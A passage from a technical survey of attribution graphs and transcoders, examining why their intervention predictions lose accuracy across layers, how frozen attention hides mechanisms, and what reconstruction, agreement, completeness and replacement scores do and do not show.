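After four layers, the prediction has exactly the right direction but is almost twice as large as the true change, giving an NMSE of 0.84. This matches the pattern in the 18-layer model, where the predicted direction gradually became less accurate and the predicted magnitude was badly wrong.

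Denominators can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. The local replacement model freezes the same recorded values whichever transcoder it uses, yet larger CLTs had worse errors in magnitude. The transcoders' own responses must contribute to that difference, perhaps because larger CLTs amplify changes more strongly.

### Feature thresholds

A prediction made from the edges alone leaves out thresholds, so it fails as soon as the intervention turns features on or off. This is more likely on a longer path because each step adds another feature that could cross its threshold. If each feature has a one-in-five chance of crossing, independently of the others, the chance that none of the four features on a path crosses is only 41%.

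Thresholds can increase the error even in the layerwise test, which applies them, because a small error in the predicted stream may put a feature on the wrong side of its threshold. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5, and a correct prediction of the stream would give it a preactivation of 0.49. If the actual prediction gives 0.52, the feature's activation is 0.52 instead of 0, so an error of 0.03 in the preactivation becomes one about seventeen times as large in the activation. The underlying MLP's neurons have no such jump at that point.

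The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* compares the effects of thresholds and denominators in a toy network with 8 layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. It flips the sign of a feature in layer 1 and measures how well the edges predict the resulting change in later preactivations.

| Layers downstream | Cosine similarity | NMSE | NMSE with true denominators frozen too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
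| 2 | 0.796 | 0.370 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.483 | 0.772 | 0.736 |

Freezing the denominators in the toy network itself removed all the error after one layer but only about 5% of it after two. The author attributes the rest to features crossing their thresholds, since about 20 of the 96 features in each layer did so.

This is a useful illustration, but it doesn't contradict Ameisen and colleagues. The toy network is built from transcoder features, so it has no MLPs for a transcoder to approximate badly. The prediction also holds fixed which features are active, whereas their layerwise test lets features switch on or off. Finally, the toy network's NMSE stays below 1, so the network doesn't reproduce the very large magnitude errors they were trying to explain.

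### Constant error nodes

Hanna and Ameisen note that the error terms are specific to the original prompt. An intervention changes the MLP's input, which would normally change the transcoder's error too, but the local replacement model still adds back the old value.

In the earlier example, where a transcoder approximates $x^2$ with $2x$, the correct error term falls from 3 to 0 as $x$ goes from 3 to 2, but the local replacement model still adds 3.

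We shouldn't count this as an extra source of error on top of the transcoder's wrong response, because the two are the same thing. The MLP's output is the transcoder's output plus the reconstruction error, so for any change in the input

$$\Delta y = \Delta\hat{y} + \Delta(y - \hat{y})$$

The replacement leaves out the last term. For small changes, this term equals the new error $(T - M)\Delta^{\ell}$ in the recursion, with the opposite sign.

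On some prompts, the omission covers nearly everything the MLPs do. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a request for malware is disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. If we changed those words' representations, the local replacement model would predict hardly any response from the MLPs at those positions.

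*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports work on the errors of sparse dictionaries, the family that includes autoencoders and transcoders. A linear function of the activations predicted part of the error vector and, more accurately, its squared length. Errors that depend on the activations in this way will change when an intervention changes the activations. According to the survey, however, these results don't show that most of every error is linearly predictable.

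*Circuit-Diff* (2026) provides indirect evidence from editing a model's weights. In 20 trials, the paper used the MEMIT editing method to change one stored fact, then built graphs with the transcoder trained on the unedited model. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that runs through features without meeting an error node. Its median fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about related, unedited facts. The paper concludes that the error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model. Editing the weights changes the MLP itself, while an intervention changes only its input, so we can't take the size of this drop as the size of the error in an ablation experiment.

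### Self-repair

When researchers damage part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while models recalled facts and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation reduces that token's score, these MLPs may lower it less, which cancels part of the ablation's effect. Both patterns appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to compensate.

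If the graph omits this compensation by later layers, its predictions will be too large, and the error will grow as more layers respond. Suppose later layers halve the true change while the prediction keeps its original length. The prediction still has the right direction but is twice as long as the true change, so the NMSE is 1.

An attribution graph can predict some self-repair, however. A late MLP feature that lowered the answer's score on the original prompt would appear in the graph with a negative edge to the logit. If an earlier feature excites it, the graph predicts that suppressing the earlier feature will also weaken the late feature's negative effect on the answer. The graph will miss compensation by features that were inactive on the original prompt, although rerunning the local replacement model can include them. Neither method can include compensation that depends on a change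 in attention patterns.

Recent work makes the more predictable kind of compensation look common. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is a response that was present before any damage. They place every intervention on a scale $\lambda$, the signed strength of a contrast between two versions of the input, and model the response of a later unit $r$ as a straight line:

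$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The first term is the unit's response when $\lambda$ is zero, and $\gamma_r$ is the gain of its response to the contrast. If the gain is −0.5, increasing $\lambda$ by 1 lowers the response by 0.5, and increasing it by 2 lowers the response by 1. An ablation is one point on this line. Across four models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, 68 of 81 downstream directions followed such a line.

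This result is encouraging because a graph of linear effects can represent a response with a constant gain. But it covers a single factual task, and 13 of the directions did not fit. Ahmad and colleagues also studied neurons and directions in the models themselves, so they don't show that transcoder features would reproduce the same gains.

McGrath and colleagues also report that ablating one layer affects only a small number of later layers. If the same is true of changes to features, most layers would pass a change on with little response, and the new errors would come from the few that respond strongly. The number of strongly responding layers between two features might then predict the error better than the total number of layers between them.

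### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributed to the decline in the 18-layer model. The table shows which of them could have contributed and how strong the evidence is.

| Cause | Could it affect the layerwise test? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder responds differently from the MLP, so error terms should change | Yes | Measured one layer at a time in Gemma 3 4B |
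| Frozen denominators | Yes | Measured for ablated heads; conjectured as the cause of errors in magnitude |
| Threshold crossings | Yes, if features switch wrongly | Measured in a toy network with no MLPs |
| Self-repair | Only through MLPs and denominators | Measured by ablating heads and layers, not by comparison with graphs |
| Changes in attention patterns | No | Ameisen and colleagues froze them in both models |

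A change in attention can add to the error in an ordinary intervention, but it can't explain a decline between two models that both used the recorded attention patterns.

Researchers could separate most of the other causes by repairing the local replacement model one part at a time. They could let its normalization denominators change with the intervention and repeat the test to check directly whether the suspicion about magnitude is right. They could also swap the real MLP back in one layer at a time, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* did on ordinary text, to see which layers contribute most of the error after an intervention.

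### Shorter paths in cross-layer transcoders

Errors build up with each step, so one remedy is to shorten the paths. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT graph and a PLT graph of the same prompt, the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using 10 million features for each. The average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs.

These averages weight each path by its influence. In the earlier example, A influences the logit through a one-edge path of strength 0.231 and a three-edge path, through B and C, of strength 0.385. The average path length is (0.231 × 1 + 0.385 × 3)/0.616 = 2.25.

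CLT paths are shorter because one feature can write to many later layers. Leaving out attention again, the predicted change in a CLT's replacement model is

$$\hat{\Delta}^{\ell+1} = \hat{\Delta}^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} T^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\hat{\Delta}^{\ell'}$$

where $T^{\ell'\to\ell}$ describes how the features that read at layer $\ell'$ change their contribution to layer $\ell$. A PLT has only the term $\ell' = \ell$, so its prediction for layer 12 depends on a stream that may have picked up errors in every layer since the intervention. A CLT can base part of that prediction on what its features read in layer 5, before most of those errors arose.

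Suppose four layers in a row amplify the same signal. If a PLT makes each step 10% too strong, the errors multiply, and the final signal is 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 times what it should be. If a single CLT feature reads the signal once and makes each of its four contributions 10% too strong, their total is only 10% too large.

Shorter paths also have fewer steps at which a feature can be missing. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if a PLT lacks the right feature for one step of an amplification chain, researchers can't trace the effect back any further. If a transcoder had a 90% chance of containing each feature, independently, the chain of seven Copenhagen features in the PLT graph would be complete about 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

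In the layerwise test, this advantage was small. One likely reason is that the shortcut introduces its own error. If the underlying model passes a signal from layer to layer, its later MLPs respond to everything that happened along the way, including effects that a direct contribution from layer 5 omits. A short path can also misdescribe the mechanism even when its predictions are good.

### Why the case studies succeed anyway

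Ameisen and colleagues suspect that several factors together explain why their case studies succeeded even though accuracy declines across layers. Some possible factors are limits of the case studies, which mostly checked the direction of change, used the layers with the largest effect, and were almost certain to confirm direct edges.

Could checking only the direction of change be enough to hide a large decline? We can estimate this from the cosine similarity between the predicted and true changes. Assume that the stream has many dimensions and that the prediction's errors are spread evenly over them. For a feature whose encoder points in a random direction, the chance that the prediction gets the sign right is $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two changes in radians. If we know that the feature's preactivation moved by $z$ times the typical amount, the chance is

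$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{c\,z}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

| Cosine similarity | Sign correct, random feature | Sign correct, feature that moved three times the typical amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 73% |

A prediction with a cosine of 0.5 and an NMSE no better than that of predicting no change would still get the direction of change right for 96% of the features that moved a lot. Case studies are most likely to examine these features.

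Grouping features also makes the predicted sign more likely to be right. At the same cosine, a feature that moved by the typical amount has a 72% chance of moving in the predicted direction. If six such features all moved the same way, and their encoders are at right angles to one another, the predicted sign of their sum has a 92% chance of being right. Errors in magnitude don't affect these figures unless they also change the direction.

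This part of the explanation holds, at least under these assumptions. A successful check of direction is therefore weak evidence about how faithful the graph is, because a graph with a cosine of 0.5 would pass most such checks almost as often as one with a cosine of 0.8.

Errors also have less chance to accumulate in the case studies. Under constrained patching, the underlying model can depart from the prediction only in the layers after the chosen range. If researchers suppress the "Analytics" features through layer 12 of the 18-layer model, only the last five MLPs can respond. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average CLT path has 2.3 edges, and the first runs from the input to a feature, so an intervention on that feature typically tests only the one or two edges between it and the output.

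The choice of layers explains less, because it wouldn't by itself make several other groups of features rise and fall as predicted.

If these explanations are right, interventions should work less well when their effects pass through more steps in the graph. The swaps by Birardi and Paulo fit this expectation. Changing only the city features worked about a third as often as changing only the state features, which are one step closer to the answer. But the two groups of features also differ in size, strength and role, which could explain some of the difference.

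A cleaner test would change individual features and record the predicted and actual change in every later feature, grouping the results by how many MLPs between the two features were free to change. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which a graph would accurately predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other.

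## What do the graphs miss by holding attention fixed?

Changing a feature can also change which words a language model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention in both the graph and its tests, so neither the prediction nor the measurement includes the effects of such shifts in attention.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's QK (query-key) circuit computes the attention pattern by scoring the residual stream at the current position, the query, against the stream at each position the head could attend to, the key. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the OV (output-value) circuit copies from each position in proportion to its weight. For a query at position $i$ and keys at positions $j$, the head's output is

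$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j$$

A small change in the stream changes this output by

$$\delta o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\delta x_j + \sum_j \delta A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

A standard attribution graph includes the sum with $\delta x_j$, which is the change in what the head copies, but omits the sum with $\delta A_{ij}$, which is the change in where the head attends.

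Suppose an attention head splits its attention between "Sally" and one other word, and the score for "Sally" is higher by 5. The head would add 4 to the "Sally" logit if it attended only to "Sally", and nothing if it attended only to the other word. A feature on "Sally" contributes 2 of the 5-point difference but doesn't affect what the head copies. The table shows what happens when we change this feature.

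| Feature multiplied by | Attention to "Sally" | Added to the logit, attention free | Added to the logit, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 0 | 95.3% | 3.81 | 3.97 |
| −2 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 3.97 |

The graph has no edge from this feature to the logit through this head, so it predicts no change. An experiment with frozen attention matches that prediction, even though the logit would change if the model ran normally.

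The table also shows why strong interventions are a particular problem. Small changes in the attention scores make little difference while a head attends almost entirely to one word, but attention can move abruptly once the scores are close together. Removing the feature lowers the logit by only 0.16, while multiplying it by −2, which is mild by the standards of the case studies, lowers the logit by 2.9.

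### Two prompts that the graphs fail to explain

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central to the computation. They report that freezing attention made their graphs essentially useless on many other prompts, and they describe two of those prompts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, edges run directly from "Sally" features on the earlier word to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they show little more than that the name was in the prompt. They don't explain why the model chose that word over all the others.

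The model probably predicts "Sally" by induction, in which an attention head finds an earlier copy of the current word ("Aunt") and attends to the word that followed it ("Sally"). Researchers had already explained this mechanism in two-layer attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues describe their graph as a kind of step backward from earlier methods.

An intervention with frozen attention would not reveal the omission. If we suppressed the features for the first "Aunt" in the real model, "Sally" might lose the information that it followed "Aunt", and the induction heads might then attend elsewhere. With frozen attention patterns, these heads would keep copying "Sally" at full strength, and we might conclude that the first "Aunt" hardly mattered.

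In the other prompt, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature for words that follow "(b)", to the "B" token itself and to features for saying "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

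They suspected that the model marks 1945 as correct, and that heads at the end of the prompt attend to this mark and copy the letter "B", which earlier heads had moved to the same position. They also mentioned another possibility, that the model gives "B" and "1945" a shared label and uses it to attend directly to the letter.

If the "correct answer" features guide attention, moving them from 1945 to 1865 should make the model attend to option C. With attention frozen, the heads would keep copying "B" whatever we did to those features. Suppressing the "B" features would still lower the "B" logit, as the graph predicts, so the graph could pass that test while omitting the reason the model chose "B".

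### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover such cases. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Because the attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

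$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m^{(i)}\,a_n^{(j)}\; v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_n \;+\; \text{terms that contain a bias or an error}$$

Here $a_m^{(i)}$ is the activation of feature $m$ at the query position, $a_n^{(j)}$ is the activation of feature $n$ at the key position, and $v_m$ and $v_n$ are the features' decoder vectors. The terms add up exactly to the score. If a hundred features are active at each position, the score for one head and one pair of words has 10,000 terms, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

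In a variant of the Aunt Sally prompt, the aunt's name is Mary Sue and Haiku has to continue "Aunt Mary". Kamath and colleagues found two separate interactions behind the attention to "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for the word after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms, such as the one between "Mary" features and features for the name of an aunt, are weak. Several less distinct interactions also contribute.

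The effects of removing the two sides of a query-key pair don't add up the way the effects of edges in a standard graph do. If the "Mary" interaction contributes 3 to the attention score, removing the query-side "Mary" features lowers the score by 3, and so does removing the key-side features for the word after "Mary". Removing both also lowers it by 3, not 6, because the two sets of features jointly produce a single term.

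The method explains individual scores, but the head's behaviour depends on how the scores at different positions compare. An interaction that adds 5 to every position's score would appear near the top of every list and have no effect on attention. To explain why a head attended to one word, we may need to know what lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative terms but have to search for them by hand. Researchers also have to linearise layer normalisation before doing the calculation. Many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query-key map according to position, so part of the score may come from information that isn't in the residual stream.

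### Putting heads into the graph

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if we know which edges of the graph depend on that head. This is hard to determine in a transcoder graph, because an edge can span many layers, and its weight then sums the contributions of many routes. At each layer, a route can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With 16 heads per layer, ten layers give 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion, even before we count the different token positions a route can pass through. Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

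Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer of the residual stream and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge can contain a chain of heads. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target $t$ at position $p_t$, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

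where $O_hV_h$ is the output-value map of head $h$. Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. A reader can start from an important edge, find the heads with the highest loadings, and then look up the feature pairs that determined where those heads attended.

The rest of each edge comes from the residual connection and the MLP. Because this design doesn't use transcoders, the effect through the MLP is no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues therefore use gradients, which may describe that effect only in the immediate neighbourhood of the prompt. They considered two alternatives, including transcoders combined with autoencoders on the attention outputs, but errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. Autoencoder features also don't form a replacement model, so researchers can't rerun a simplified copy after an intervention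 and compare it with the real model layer by layer, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

### What happened when researchers redirected attention

Kamath and colleagues tested these explanations by changing features only where particular heads read them, leaving what the heads copy unchanged. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads seemed to attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers selected the roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads with high loadings on the edges from "Sally" and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

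They also traced how the information that "Sally" followed "Aunt" reached the "Sally" position. One group of heads carried nearly all the strong edges between the two words. These heads attended to "Aunt" mostly because "first name" features on the query side interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

When asked in French for the opposite of "petit", Haiku outputs "grand". The earlier graph showed that features for "small" excited features for "large", but not why. The new method traced these edges to a limited set of attention heads, whose scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made Haiku output near-synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

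For the World War II question, the heads that connected the answer to option B were attending to "correct answer" features. Part of this attention came from the query-side bias, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more so when the prompt calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, but they could not fully explain how the model recognises the correct answer. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid the contributions from other words.

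The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question. When the question said "yellow", features on "banana" excited a feature for plausible properties, and when it said "red", broadly similar features on "banana" excited one for contradictory statements. The attention heads, rather than the source features, explained the difference. One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set, the discordance heads, does so when they don't.

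A standard graph would show edges from the banana features in either case, but not that the choice of head determines the answer. To test this account, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate intervention strengths. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required stronger interventions, perhaps because a statement counts as correct only if it passes every one of several checks. The same heads seemed to separate correct from incorrect sums in questions such as whether 18 + 5 = 23.

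These results are good evidence that the feature pairs influence attention and the answer, but they mostly concern the direction of the effects, not their size. The pair terms could in principle predict the new attention pattern numerically, by recalculating the scores at every position and applying the softmax, but Kamath and colleagues don't report how accurate such predictions would be.

### Replacing attention with sparse modules

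Another approach is to train a sparse replacement for attention, like the transcoders that replace the MLP. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe preliminary attempts at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to reproduce the output of a real one. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

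Jermyn and colleagues' multi-token transcoders worked better. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another, using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns to move its activation between them. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they needed about two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that the model spreads one attention function over several heads, so studying heads individually may miss it. But multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. It was hard to rebuild the patterns from simple query-key features with a normalised error as low as about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features reasonable.

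*Low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, computes its own attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each attention layer with a large set of heads that each copy one number per token and write it in one direction. A Lorsa head can therefore be a node in a graph, much like a transcoder feature. In a two-layer transformer, a graph of induction built with Lorsa and transcoders includes the query-key step missing from the Aunt Sally graph.

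*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies this method to Leela Chess Zero, a network that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. In each of its 15 layers, the paper replaces the 32 attention heads with 16,384 Lorsa features, 30 of which are active at each square. The reconstruction figures given earlier cover both the Lorsa modules and the transcoders, but the Lorsa modules explained less of the variance in the middle layers.

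In one position, White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of 28.75%. Three Lorsa features seemed to carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Removing their attention between the two squares lowered the probability to 23.35%, and reversing the sign of what the features wrote lowered it to 0.7%. In another experiment, the researchers took a feature for squares defended by the opposing rook and copied it onto h7, which the rook doesn't defend. The probability of the queen move fell to 9.32%, as we would expect if the network now treated the pawn as protected.

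Removing the attention had only a small effect, which suggests that the network has sources of information about the bishop other than these three connections. The edges in the paper's graphs come from interventions in the real network rather than linear calculations, so the experiments don't show whether a linear graph with Lorsa features would have predicted the results.

Lorsa graphs are now available for a language model too, Qwen3-1.7B, through a tool announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The tool uses Lorsa modules and transcoders from the research group OpenMOSS, and lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to each Lorsa node's attention. The announcement gives no figures for how well these graphs predict the effects of interventions.

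Another approach is to simplify the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, then fits cross-layer transcoders to both versions. In one comparison, five heads explained 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, while the original needed more than forty. To explain 90%, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions on average. This should make attention easier to trace, but the graphs describe the retrained model and not necessarily the original GPT-2. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* analyzes the unmodified model without building a replacement. It uses a single run to identify the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

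### Frozen against free attention in tests

We could measure how much freezing attention matters by running every intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to change, and scoring the same graph's predictions against both results. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

The closest result is a side experiment by Kamath and colleagues on the Aunt Sally prompt. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when attention isn't frozen and one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. Freezing attention would prevent this compensation, so it can make an intervention look stronger than it would be in normal operation. In the example at the start of this section, freezing attention instead hid an effect that depended on it. We therefore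 can't correct for frozen attention by assuming that it always exaggerates effects or always understates them.

Comparing separate studies doesn't show how much freezing attention matters either. The correlation between influence and effect was similar in the image generator, where attention could change in response to the intervention, and in the 18-layer language model, where it was frozen. But the two tests also used different networks, transcoders and kinds of intervention, and these differences could have masked any loss of accuracy from freezing attention.

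The chess study gives some reason to think that effects through attention can be nearly linear. It varied the strength of interventions on ten features in each of 100 positions and let attention respond. The probability of the network's preferred move changed almost in a straight line with intervention strength, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. A linear graph could represent such effects if its edges included changes in attention. However, the correlation measures only how straight the line is, so an edge computed with frozen attention could still have the wrong slope or even the wrong sign. Most randomly chosen features also probably have small effects, and almost any smooth response looks straight over a small range.

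The acronym prompt from the earlier case studies would be a good first test for directly comparing interventions with attention frozen and free. In its graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns. If they are right, suppressing the "National" features should affect the answer little when attention is frozen and considerably more when it is free.

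## Do good reconstruction and completeness scores show that a graph is faithful?

Testing a graph by intervention takes many runs of the model, and the result depends on choices such as how strong the change is and whether attention can respond. Papers therefore often report scores that need less computation, which researchers calculate on ordinary prompts without suppressing or amplifying any feature. These are usually reconstruction error, next-token agreement, completeness and replacement. Ameisen and colleagues class the last three as measures of sufficiency, meaning how much of the model's behaviour the features account for. They treat mechanistic faithfulness as a separate question and test it with perturbation experiments.

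### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error measures how much a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's output on ordinary text. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million features, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features.

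Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, use the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. At layer $\ell$ it is

$$\text{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the average MLP output. An FVU of 1 is what we would get by always predicting the average. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, their best CLT had an FVU of 27.07%, averaged over 36 layers. In a single layer, an FVU of that size would mean that the typical error is about half as long as the variation the transcoder is trying to reproduce (√0.27 ≈ 0.52).

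The FVU varies widely between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer ten active features, it was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. Graphs whose important steps lie in the middle layers may therefore have larger error nodes than the average FVU suggests. Letting the CLT distribute the same total number of features across layers lowered the FVU in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 points but worsened reconstruction in the last nine layers.

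Even a very low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a transcoder responds correctly to an intervention, because the change in the MLP's output is usually small compared with the whole output. Suppose an MLP's output has length 1 and the transcoder reproduces it perfectly. An intervention on the input then adds a vector of length 0.2 at right angles to the MLP's output, but the transcoder's output stays the same. The transcoder's NMSE is only about 4% (0.04/1.04) when measured on the whole output, but 100% when measured on the change. Researchers normally measure reconstruction error only on unchanged inputs, where it would be zero in this example.

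### Next-token agreement

Researchers measure agreement by replacing all the MLPs with transcoders, without adding back the errors, and checking whether the most likely next token stays the same. This is harder than reconstructing each layer separately, because every transcoder after the first layer receives inputs altered by earlier errors. Agreement therefore depends partly on how transcoders respond to changed inputs, so it is more relevant to interventions than reconstruction error is. But these changes come from the replacement model's own errors, and they may be very different from the changes caused by suppressing a feature.

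The choice of prompts strongly affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues' figure of 50% is for tokens that the 18-layer model predicted with a confidence below 80%, where small errors matter more. An error of 1 logit can reverse a prediction when the top two tokens have probabilities of 55% and 45%, a gap of 0.2 logits, but not when they have 99% and 1%, a gap of 4.6 logits. A replacement model that agreed on 98% of easy prompts and 50% of difficult ones would score 88% on a set with four easy prompts for every difficult one.

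*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 98.7% agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, but its prompts constrain the model's answer much more. The paper used 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks, so 98.7% is 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer. In one task, the model only has to continue with "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" or "NONE". The average KL divergence between the two models' outputs was 0.0004, about the same as if there were only two possible tokens and the probability of one changed from 65% to 63.7%.

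The paper's description of this test also doesn't state whether the replacement model included the error terms. If it did, the two models' outputs would match by construction on an unchanged prompt, apart from rounding.

The paper says that the 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason for a negative result. In the 0.6B model, ablating the most important features for extracting or retrieving a fact had no more effect than ablating random features. But transcoders could reproduce the model's answers on these prompts and still lack features through which an intervention would change those answers.

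### Completeness and replacement

The other two scores describe a particular graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* defines completeness as the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence from the start of the graph to the output that begins at an embedding and passes only through features.

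Let $\mathbf{A}$ be the normalised matrix used to calculate influence, and let $w_t$ be node $t$'s influence on the output, with $w = 1$ for the output logit itself. For a graph with one logit,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\left(1 - \sum_{e} \mathbf{A}_{t,e}\right)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_i w_i$$

Here $t$ runs over the features and the logit, $e$ over the error nodes and $i$ over the embeddings. Replacement is the probability that the backward walk described earlier ends at an embedding rather than an error node.

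The table shows how errors entering at different points affect the scores of a graph with a single path, from an embedding through features F1, F2 and F3 to a logit.

| Input from error nodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 20% of every node's input | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 20% of every node's input, with F2 and F3 removed from the path | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| All of F1's input | 0.75 | 0 |

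In the last row, the graph fully explains F2, F3 and the logit, so the completeness score is 0.75. But the path to the answer begins at an error node, so nothing connects the prompt to the answer and the replacement score is zero.

With 20% errors at every step, completeness stays at 0.80 whatever the length of the path, while replacement is 0.8 multiplied by itself once per edge. The same effect probably explains most of the difference between CLTs and PLTs in an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

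| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The average path lengths given earlier were 2.3 edges for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table. This check is rough because those lengths were reported with a different example, but it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mainly from its shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step. Shorter paths raise the score whether or not they match the underlying model's computation.

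The replacement score can also be perfect for a trivial reason. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from the MLPs' own neurons instead of transcoder features. When all the neurons are included, the score is 1.0 because they produce the whole MLP output and leave no error. Comparing the two kinds of graph is informative only when both have the same number of active units. At 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, but another group of transcoders, trained with a fixed number of active features, did not.

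### The cost of pruning

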